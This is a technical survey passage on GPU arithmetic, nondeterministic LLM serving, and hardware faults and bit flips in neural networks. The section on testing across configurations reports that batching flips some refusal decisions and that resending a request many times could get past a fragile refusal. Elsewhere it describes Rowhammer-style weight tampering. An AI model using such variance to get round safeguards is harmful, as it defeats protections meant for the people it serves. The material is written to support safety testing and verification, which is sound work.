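*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes using models of GPU arithmetic for audits. Someone who pays a cloud provider to run a large AI model may suspect that the provider secretly runs a smaller, cheaper one. An auditor can repeat the calculation, but if the auditor's machine rounds differently, even an honest provider's results will not match. Hawkeye reproduces the tensor core's matrix multiplication on an ordinary CPU, so a mismatch in that step cannot be due to the hardware's rounding. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the provider used.

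Hawkeye tests the order of addition by filling a group of terms with large numbers that cancel, such as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, and setting every other term to 2⁻²⁰. If the unit adds that group first, the large numbers cancel before any small term is added, and the result is the same as if the whole group were zero. Otherwise, some small terms are lost when they are added to large ones. Trying every group showed that Ampere adds c and the first eight products, then adds the other eight to that total. Hopper adds all sixteen at once. These results and Hawkeye's findings about unadjusted products and the lowest exponent agree with Khattak and Mikaitis's models.

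The simulators matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. Badash and colleagues also report a perfect match for multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each of which takes 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop processor. They tested only Nvidia's Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips. Hawkeye does not yet reproduce attention, convolutions or a complete model.

One example in the paper does not fit these models. The paper reports that the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) is 0 on an L40S (Ada Lovelace) and 0.0020 on an A100, but it also finds that the two generations add in the same way. When a unit with 24 bits after the point adds terms to 65,504, it drops everything below 2⁻⁹ (about 0.00195), so both chips should return 0. Perhaps the software on the A100 did not send all four products to the unit together, in which case the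 difference came from a software layer that none of these models describes.

### Restating the error bound

Murray's certificates assume that each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴. Nvidia's units can exceed this bound when they truncate the final result, because truncation has a relative error of up to 2⁻²³. Losing bits during alignment is a bigger problem, since the size of that error depends on the largest term rather than on the result of any single addition.

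Suppose c is 1 and each of four products is 1.5 · 2⁻²⁴. The V100 drops all four products and returns 1, so the error is 6 · 2⁻²⁴. Four float32 additions that round to nearest would have a total error of at most about 4 · 2⁻²⁴. A certificate based on the usual bound could therefore be false on this chip.

A valid bound follows from the steps of the addition. Let N be the number of products, F the number of bits kept after the point, and e the largest exponent among the terms. Each of the N + 1 terms loses less than 2^(e−F). If S is the sum of the shortened terms, then for Nvidia's units

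|d − exact value| ≤ (N + 1) · 2^(e−F) + 2⁻²³ · |S|,

as long as nothing overflows and d is not subnormal. The last term covers the final truncation. AMD's chips need different formulas, and the MI100's is the simplest because it rounds only once. A longer dot product goes through the unit in blocks, with the result of one block as the c of the next, and the errors of the blocks add up.

For float16 on the H100, with a largest exponent of 0, the first part of the bound is 17 · 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.0000005. For the chip's 8-bit hardware, it is 33 · 2⁻¹³, or about 0.004. Few safety margins could cover that much error over many blocks.

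The exponent e must be the one the unit uses, which can be higher than the size of the term suggests. In float16, 2⁻²⁰ is subnormal, and the format stores all subnormal numbers with the exponent −14. Multiplying 2⁻²⁰ by 2¹⁴ gives 2⁻⁶, but Hawkeye's tests on Ampere indicate that the unit aligns this product as if its exponent were 0. The other terms then lose six more bits than the product's size would suggest.

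Verifiers that use intervals have a similar problem. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are sound if the verifier follows the machine's order of operations, but here there is no sequence of rounded additions to follow. Evaluating only an interval's endpoints on a model of the chip would not give sound bounds either, because a larger input can give a smaller result. With four products of 2⁻²⁴, the V100 returns 1 + 2⁻²³ if c is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, but only 1 if c is 1. An explicit error allowance like the one above avoids this difficulty.

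### How far to trust a specification inferred from tests

All of these bounds depend on models that researchers inferred from tests, and a model can pass many tests and still be wrong. The MI300 model, for example, had passed at least a million random tests in every format before a later run of 1.25 million float16 tests found a mismatch. After another repair, the model passed ten million tests.

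Khattak and colleagues calculated how often a model could still be wrong after such a result. If the model is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Assuming that every value of p was equally likely beforehand, ten million passes leave a one-in-a-million chance that p is above 1.38 · 10⁻⁶. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion dot products of the length they tested, so at that rate almost 6,000 of them could be wrong. The calculation applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, whereas an attacker like the one who altered the digit classifiers would look for inputs on which the model is wrong.

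An auditor who compares results bit by bit needs a model of the processor's arithmetic that is right in every detail. The error bound depends only on the block size, the number of bits kept and the final rounding, so a small mistake elsewhere in the model may do no harm. For example, Valpey and colleagues' model sometimes gives a product too high an exponent and therefore overestimates how many bits the other terms lose, but an error bound based on it would still be valid.

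A theorem about a network running on one of these chips would have to include the hypothesis that the chip matches the model, as TorchLean does for native arithmetic. The evidence for this covers only the chips and instructions tested, and Nvidia's manual does not guarantee that the next generation will behave the same way. Users must therefore still trust the chip without proof, but they now have a precise statement of what they are trusting.

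### What the new standards settle

Standards could replace some of this guesswork, but so far they have mostly covered number formats. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, covers the shortest formats in Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, written by engineers from seven companies, including Nvidia and AMD. A graphics extension that the Khronos Group (2026) approved in June 2026 still used version 1.0 as its reference.

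In these formats, 32 numbers share one scale factor, a power of two, and each number takes up 8, 6 or 4 bits. Before scaling, a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The specification defines what each bit pattern means and requires support for rounding to nearest when software converts numbers to these formats. It leaves the internal precision and order of operations in dot products "implementation-defined", so two compliant chips can return different sums. It also doesn't define the result of converting a NaN to 4 or 6 bits. Those two sizes have no bit pattern for NaN, so an invalid result may become an ordinary number unless the software marks the whole block as NaN through its scale factor.

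IEEE P3109, the draft standard that Chang and colleagues formalised in Lean, goes further by defining a family of formats together with their operations. Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026) describe it in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*. Four parameters determine a format: its total number of bits, its precision, whether it includes negative numbers, and whether it includes infinities. Every format has exactly one NaN and no negative zero. The draft also defines how to fit a result into a format, with an explicit rule for rounding and another for values that are too large. Wintersteiger (2025) applies formal verification to the draft in *Formal Verification of the IEEE P3109 Standard for Binary Floating-Point Formats*.

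P3109 is not yet in force. IEEE authorised the project in February 2023 and released version 4.0 of the draft on 26 June 2026 (IEEE, 2026). This version states that nobody may use it to claim conformance. It includes a dot product for blocks of numbers and an example of how a manufacturer could declare that its dot product is approximate, but its recommendations on the accuracy of sums and dot products are in a non-binding annex. Khattak and Mikaitis, who cite a draft from January 2026, note that chips can conform without supporting such operations. If a manufacturer did declare an error limit for its dot products, a verifier could use that figure instead of one inferred from tests.

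## Language model servers that answer the same request differently

The matrix units in graphics processors follow undocumented but consistent rules, so the same instruction and inputs always give the same bits. A language model running on these chips can still give different answers to the same question, even with random sampling turned off.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Servers usually draw the next token at random with these probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the server always takes the token with the highest score, so the same request should always produce the same text.

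### Other people's requests

The timing of a GPU's parallel threads affects only operations that add each partial result to a total as soon as it arrives, and computing a language model's scores normally involves none of these. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. The company disagreed with a common explanation, that timing causes the variation in servers' answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), for example, wrote in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the order of a sum depends on how the GPU schedules its threads.

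The main cause is batching, in which a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and computes them together, because a GPU is most efficient when it has a lot of work. The software picks a GPU program, or kernel, that suits the size of the group. When the group is large, each core can compute whole dot products by itself. A small group would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each dot product among several cores and add the partial sums at the end, which changes the summation order.

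In exact arithmetic, the result for one request does not depend on the other requests processed with it. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each. The server would return exactly the same results if it received the same set of requests again, but a user does not see or control what other people send.

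The order can also change when the server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored intermediate results from an earlier request that began with the same words.

### A near-tie between two words

Language models often compute in bfloat16, whose numbers are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. Suppose the score for "know" is the sum of 20 and four terms of 1/16, while "have" scores 20.125. The sum of 20 and 1/16 is halfway between 20 and 20.125, and it rounds to 20.

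| Order of addition | Score for "know" | Score for "have" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 first, then each 1/16 in turn | 20 | 20.125 | have |
| The four small terms first, then 20 | 20.25 | 20.125 | know |

Real kernels usually keep running totals in float32 and round to bfloat16 only between operations, so a single sum rarely goes this wrong, but small differences from many layers can have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues show a real case with these two words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. Softmax turns a score gap of g into a probability ratio of e^g. The ratio in the first run, 1.133, corresponds to a gap of 0.125, which is exactly one bfloat16 step, so the lead that disappeared was probably a single rounding step.

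The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two texts can differ from that point on. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

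### Test scores that depend on the hardware

Both birthplaces are correct, but a similar divergence can change the result of a long calculation. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero in twelve configurations, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In bfloat16, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and the standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. Both figures were zero in float32.

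The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although its text diverged on more than 90% of the problems. Float32 reduced that share to 2.2%. Higher precision makes rounding less likely to flip a near-tie, but the result still depends on the order of operations. Float32 also roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to float32 just before each multiplication, which uses 34% less memory than full float32 and is nearly as stable.

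### The faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that one fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from mixed precision.

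In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The models computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler ran some operations in float32, so operations gave different results for which token was most probable. In a simplified example, one operation finds a highest probability of 0.4012 in float32, and another keeps only the tokens that reach this value. In bfloat16 the same probability rounds to 0.4004, so the most probable token is dropped. The compiler was working as designed, because a default setting permits the extra precision.

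Anthropic's engineers first added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different fault in approximate top-k, a method the servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

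Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The company switched to an exact method and moved more operations to float32. An allowance for rounding error would not have covered this fault, since the dropped token could have been much more probable than any other.

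### Servers that repeat themselves exactly

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, an ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free. The batch-invariant one always fills pieces of 256 first, which gives three full pieces and a last one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used open-source server, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

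Several systems now offer such runs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a built-in mode, still in beta, for certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. SGLang, another open-source server, has a deterministic mode that works with several attention kernels, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode had an average slowdown of about 34% at launch. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 use batch-invariant kernels in both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

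But what exactly do these modes promise? Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a formal definition. Let W be the configuration, which comprises the weights, the number formats and everything else about the platform and software that affects the values. A server is deterministic if

for any two runs under W, and any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, the scores and tokens agree bit for bit at every position that both runs reach.

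The sampler state includes the random seed, so the definition also covers temperatures above zero. Batching, prompt splitting and stored results are not part of W, so the server may vary them as long as the output stays the same. Qin and colleagues compared pairs of score lists from runs that differed only in these respects. The table gives totals across their four groups of tests.

| Server and mode | Attention kernel | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 784 |
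|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | Triton | 784 | 784 |

vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so the mode's failures with Gemma 3 do not contradict its documentation. But they show that passing such a test with one model is weak evidence that the mode will pass with another. Some of Gemma's layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text, and how FlashAttention 3 handles this limit depends on the longest text in the batch.

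Vosti, the server in the last row, comes with a machine-checked proof of determinism. One part shows that every stored intermediate result equals what a fresh computation on the same text would give. The other part shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a request whether it runs in a batch or alone. The proof needs no model of rounding, so it works even though the arithmetic of matrix units is undocumented, provided the unit treats a request's numbers the same way wherever they sit in the batch. Users still have to trust the kernel compiler, the GPU, the verifier's translation of the kernels and the link between the two parts of the proof. Vosti runs on only one GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

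Determinism is also a weaker property than correctness. Qin and colleagues note that a server would satisfy their definition of determinism if its scores were always zero or if it never answered.

Other researchers have reduced the slowdown. Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, a server that chooses kernels by batch size can get different results, because two kernels may round the same sum differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds the few values through which the batch influences this choice and fixes them before the server starts. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the ordinary kernels and pads the batches to a fixed shape.

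### Training with one program and serving with another

Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers, usually uses two programs. A fast server generates the answers, and a training program then recomputes their probabilities and adjusts the weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights and inputs are identical.

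The standard update assumes that the answers were sampled from the probabilities it adjusts. If they were not, each answer needs a correction factor, the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability on the server. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so a consistent difference of 0.1% per token would grow to a factor of 60 over 4,096 tokens. Real differences partly cancel, but the reward still collapsed partway through when Thinking Machines Lab trained without correction factors. Training went smoothly with the factors, and also when the training program and the server produced identical bits. Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in another model, from a reward of 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps, while their bit-identical run reached 0.843.

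The factors correct the update but leave the two programs different. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that the best weights for the training program may not be the best for the server. This is another implementation gap, and it remains after training ends. The paper proposes narrowing it by replacing bfloat16 with the more precise float16.

### From one configuration to another

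The evidence that a large language model is safe is mostly test results, each from a particular configuration. Average scores seem to transfer fairly well to other configurations, but a single answer is much weaker evidence of what the model will do in another one. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an ordinary SGLang server, the text of a Qwen model's answers changed on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems and the final answer changed on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

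*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. In a first study of three small models, an automated scorer found changed safety labels in 0.51% of cases. A manual check confirmed 17 of 63 candidates, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the measured rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspicious cases from the first study, ordinary vLLM reproduced 22 changes, while its batch-invariant mode reproduced none.

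These rates indicate how well a safety test in one configuration applies to another. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no unsafe answer, the unsafe rate in that configuration is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If a new configuration turns at most a fraction f of the answers from safe to unsafe, its unsafe rate is below about 0.3% + f. This limit is 0.46% for f = 0.16% and 2.69% for f = 2.39%. Here f serves the same purpose as the deviation bound in Murray's certificates, but it is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts outside that sample.

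A specification can reduce the need for such estimates by stating what the result depends on:

| Item | What to state | What happened where it was left open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file, including any compression | Compressed copies behaved differently from the original |
| Precision | The format of each operation, and whether the compiler may exceed it | Anthropic's servers dropped the most probable token |
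| Kernels | Chip, number of GPUs, software versions and the rule for choosing kernels | A reasoning model's contest score varied by several problems |
| Batching | That every batch, prompt split and stored prefix gives the same result | One question received 80 different answers |
| Sampling | Temperature, seed, rule for ties, exact or approximate top-k | Other users' sampling settings changed seeded answers in SGLang |

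On the first row, Kaya (2026) found in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that compressing a model to lower precision can make it comply with harmful requests more or less often. The SGLang result in the last row comes from Xin and colleagues, who saw it in deterministic mode whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

A specification should fix everything except batching, because an operator cannot control what other people send. Even then, the guarantee holds for only one kind of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant kernels depend on the GPU's architecture, and aims to produce identical results across architectures.

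### Exact repetition or tolerance

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the randomness of language models is no reason to accept small numerical differences. If a server normally gives the same answer to the same request, any difference between two runs points to a fault or an undisclosed change. Otherwise, engineers have to decide how much difference is normal, and they can miss a fault whose effects fall within that tolerance. Anthropic's engineers faced this difficulty with a prompt that failed only some of the time. Repeatable results also help auditors, whether they rerun a request on the same kind of GPU or reproduce its arithmetic on a CPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical bits from repeated runs once the GPU model, software versions, compression format, kernel variant and division of work among GPUs were fixed.

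The argument for tolerating these differences is that a safe system should not depend on the last bit of a score. If a refusal failed in eight runs out of 1,000, as often as the minority answer about Feynman's birthplace appeared, someone who sent the request 100 times would have about a 55% chance of getting past it, assuming the runs were independent. A deterministic server would refuse the same request every time, but the user could change a comma, which disturbs the scores far more than rounding does. Most chat services also deliberately draw tokens at random, and Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, aiming for equal quality rather than identical bits.

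Exact repetition is therefore worthwhile for finding faults and checking what a provider ran, but it does not make the model itself safer. A deterministic server can hide a fragile refusal, because a test that passes once will pass every time it is repeated in the same configuration. Safety testers should deliberately vary the batch size and hardware, and sample several answers per prompt, as Yuan and colleagues recommend for accuracy tests. They can choose which models to examine first by counting how often each model's text changes between batch settings. Across Kadadekar's 15 models, this count had a correlation of 0.91 with changes in the scored answers, whereas the type of safety training had no detectable relation to those changes.

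## Processor faults and flipped bits

The guarantees described so far assume that the machine follows its rules, even where the manufacturer has not published them. But a stored weight sometimes changes while the controller is running, or a processor multiplies incorrectly without reporting an error. A proof covers such faults only if the semantics includes them.

### How hardware goes wrong

A particle, such as a cosmic ray, can turn a stored 0 into a 1 without damaging the memory chip. If the bit is part of a weight, the network keeps computing with the wrong weight until the software reloads the correct value.

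Processors can also miscalculate because of a manufacturing defect or wear. If the program finishes normally and nothing reports the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a processor at Facebook on which one core always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. A program used the same power function to work out the size of compressed files. When the result was zero, the program skipped the file, so files went missing from a database.

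Attackers can also flip bits on purpose. In some memory chips, activity in one area disturbs the bits next to it, an effect known as Rowhammer. An attacker may therefore be able to alter a network's weights without permission to write to them.

### What one flip does to a weight

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the number format. Float32 stores 0.5 with the exponent bits 01111110, or 126. The format subtracts 127 to get the exponent, so the value is 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 126 to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷.

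| Stored number | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in float32 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5 in float32 | Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 1 in float32 | Top exponent bit | ∞ |
| 1.5 in float32 | Top exponent bit | NaN |
| 64 as an 8-bit integer | Sign bit | −64 |
| 64 as an 8-bit integer | Last bit | 65 |

A network with 8-bit weights multiplies each stored integer by a step size, usually chosen so that the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps. Flipping one bit changes a weight by at most 128 steps, barely more than the size of that largest weight. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, mention that Tesla's self-driving chip stores its weights as 8-bit integers. They consider proofs about float32 networks hardly worthwhile, because attackers can almost always find a damaging flip in an exponent.

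### Faults as part of the semantics

A fault model states which hardware errors a guarantee allows for, and how many. A simple one for memory lets the program run with any weights W′ that differ from the stored weights W in at most k bits. The guarantee then becomes:

for every input x with P(x), every W′ that differs from W in at most k bits, and every run on x that the platform permits with the weights W′, the outcome satisfies Q.

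When k = 0, this is the earlier condition for a healthy machine. The number of cases grows quickly with k. The largest network in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has about 170,000 parameters. If each had eight bits, there would be 1.36 million possible single flips and about 9.2 × 10¹¹ pairs. At one millisecond per case, a verifier would need 23 minutes for the single flips and 29 years for the pairs. A millisecond is optimistic, because each case is a separate verification problem that covers every allowed input.

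A bound on the number of flipped weight bits does not cover errors in the arithmetic itself, which follow different patterns. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of faults in a GPU's logic gates, totaling more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority of the flip patterns. Some faulty results were NaN, infinity or zero, and the errors recurred at regular intervals across the GPU's parallel threads.

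### Checking many flips at once

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first tool to verify that no bit flip can make a network violate a given property. Their fault model allows up to n flipped bits in each of m parameters (weights or biases). The tool handles m = 1, so with n = 1 it covers exactly the single-bit flips.

A weight stored as 64 steps of 0.01 has the value 0.64. Flipping one bit can change the 64 to −64, 0, 65, 66, 68, 72, 80 or 96. BFAVerifier covers all eight cases by analysing two networks, one in which the weight can be anything from 0 to 0.96 and one in which it is −0.64. If the neuron feeding this weight has a value between 1 and 2, the product lies between 0 and 1.92 in the first network and between −1.28 and −0.64 in the second. The tool carries these ranges through the remaining layers as linear bounds, much as GPUPoly does for uncertain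 inputs. If the correct label has the highest score throughout both ranges, all eight flips are harmless.

If the analysis fails, the tool splits the range. Here, 0 to 0.96 becomes 0 alone and 0.65 to 0.96, which removes values that no flip can produce. Any parameters that remain unresolved go to a mixed-integer solver. For a parameter w with possible altered values v₁ to v_R, the solver gets

w′ = w + (v₁ − w)δ₁ + … + (v_R − w)δ_R,

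where each δ is 0 or 1 and exactly one δ across all unresolved parameters is 1. The solver looks for a flip and an input that together violate the property. If it proves that there are none, the network tolerates every flip in the fault model.

Up to four bit flips can turn an 8-bit parameter into any of 162 other values, so analyzing ranges of values takes much less time than checking each value separately. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on samples of parameters from MNIST networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons. For 8-bit parameters, the separate checks took about 488 GPU hours, while the range analysis took about 15 and gave almost the same results.

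They checked every parameter only in smaller networks. The table counts verification tasks, with a limit of one hour for each.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 or 5 layers of 10 to 50 neurons (8 bits, one flip, unchanged images) | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 or 5 layers of 100 neurons | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

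The aircraft networks did worst. They were retrained versions of the ACAS Xu networks with 8-bit parameters, and each satisfied its property before any flip. Of the 165 tasks, 102 concerned Property 3, which forbids advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. These tasks tested 34 networks three times each, allowing up to one, two and four flips in a single parameter. BFAVerifier found a harmful flip in 100 of the 102 tasks, so one flipped bit is enough to break the property in at least 32 of the 34 networks. Yet the range analysis had proved more than 99% of the individual parameters safe, so a developer could protect only the few that remain.

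Verifying the network against two altered parameters would be much harder, because the larger of the 100-neuron networks has about 130,000 parameters and therefore 8.4 billion pairs. Zhang and colleagues leave grouping these pairs to future work. The solver stage also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, so its proofs need a separate allowance for rounding.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a theoretical reason why uncertain weights are harder to handle than uncertain inputs. When the weights are unknown too, the formulas multiply unknowns by each other rather than by known constants. Wurm proves that when each parameter can take any real value in a small range, verification is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLU or any other nonlinear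 function, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The theorem fits analogue chips, whose weights can drift continuously. Bit flips allow only finitely many values, and Zhang and colleagues classify their version of the problem as NP-complete.

### Silent errors in data centres

In 2021, Dixit and colleagues reported that tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines had found hundreds of processors that miscalculated. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described similar faults at Google and called the affected cores "mercurial" because the errors come and go. The paper reports that such cores are extremely rare, but that a small change in the code can greatly change how often they fail.

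Newer figures from Google are more precise. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms. Meta (2025) also reports about one in a thousand devices. Google added checks to thousands of AI training jobs and found that accelerators known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked computing, or about one every 45 days per chip.

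Even rare defects can affect a large training run because it uses many chips. At Google's rates, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 defective ones and produce a wrong output roughly every three days. This estimate is rough because it treats the median chip as typical and ignores the removal of chips that fail tests. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite figures of a similar order: six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and one event every week or two for Gemini.

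Ma and colleagues also trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and compared every step with a healthy machine. They used deterministic software, so any difference had to come from the hardware. In the worst case, an average of 2.9% of the values in the forward attention step were wrong. Three machines showed no errors in that experiment. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were too large by a factor of hundreds or more. The errors had a modest effect on each update, at most 5.1% of the gradient's length. During pre-training, the training loss stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. During fine-tuning, some machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the model.

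A smaller error can do more damage than a larger one. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that faults in the query and key calculations of attention caused more lasting damage than faults in several other parts of the model, which caused larger disturbances that faded sooner.

Errors can also persist when a finished model is running. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes an image classifier running on a chip in a proton beam. In one batch, its first 61 answers were as expected, but it labelled the next 39 images "bird", although the test set contained no birds. The program raised no exception and the system log recorded nothing.

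### What each defence lets a theorem assume

Each defence can replace part of the assumption that the hardware is perfect with something weaker.

| Defence | What a theorem may assume | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | The weights are correct if at most one bit per memory word has flipped | Several flips in one word, and all errors in arithmetic |
| Exact checksum on an integer matrix product | No row of the product contains exactly one wrong entry | Errors that cancel, and faults outside the product |
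| Checksum with a tolerance in floating point | The errors in each row add up to less than a known limit | The same, and errors below the limit |
| Two copies that must agree | The output is correct if at most one copy is faulty | Both copies make the same error |
| Range check | Each checked value lies within its limits | A wrong value inside the limits |

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, which typically let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. If a fault model allows only one flip per word in this memory, those flips are harmless. But Dixit and colleagues point out that the memory does not protect the calculation, because many of the circuits that process the data have no error-correcting codes.

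A checksum can protect a matrix product. If C = A · B, the sum of each row of C must equal the result of multiplying A by the row sums of B. Take

A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8), so C = (19 22; 43 50).

The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, which match the row sums of C. If a fault changes the 22 in C to 26, the first row adds up to 45 instead of 41, so the check detects the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million operations, compared with 69 billion multiplications for the product itself. Even so, *V-ABFT* (2026) reports an average slowdown of about 12% on Ascend AI chips.

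The program has to compute the row sums of the weights before a fault occurs and store them safely. If it computes them from corrupted weights, they will match the corrupted product.

The check is exact for integers as long as nothing overflows. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes an existing scheme that adds weighted row and column sums and can repair any errors confined to two rows and two columns.

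In floating point, rounding makes the two sides differ even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. Khosla explains in *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) that the classical formula multiplies the length of the dot products by the unit roundoff and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For a length of 4,096, the result is 0.0002 in float32 but 16 in bfloat16 (Khosla gives 32 because he uses a unit roundoff twice as large). Because 16 is far above that limit, he measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one GPU and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications.

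When Khosla flipped single bits in the products, the check caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent but missed all 600 test cases with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Khosla reports that when Ma and colleagues tried a float32 checksum on their 15 faulty machines, it missed the corruption on 14, probably because the errors were small compared with the matrices.

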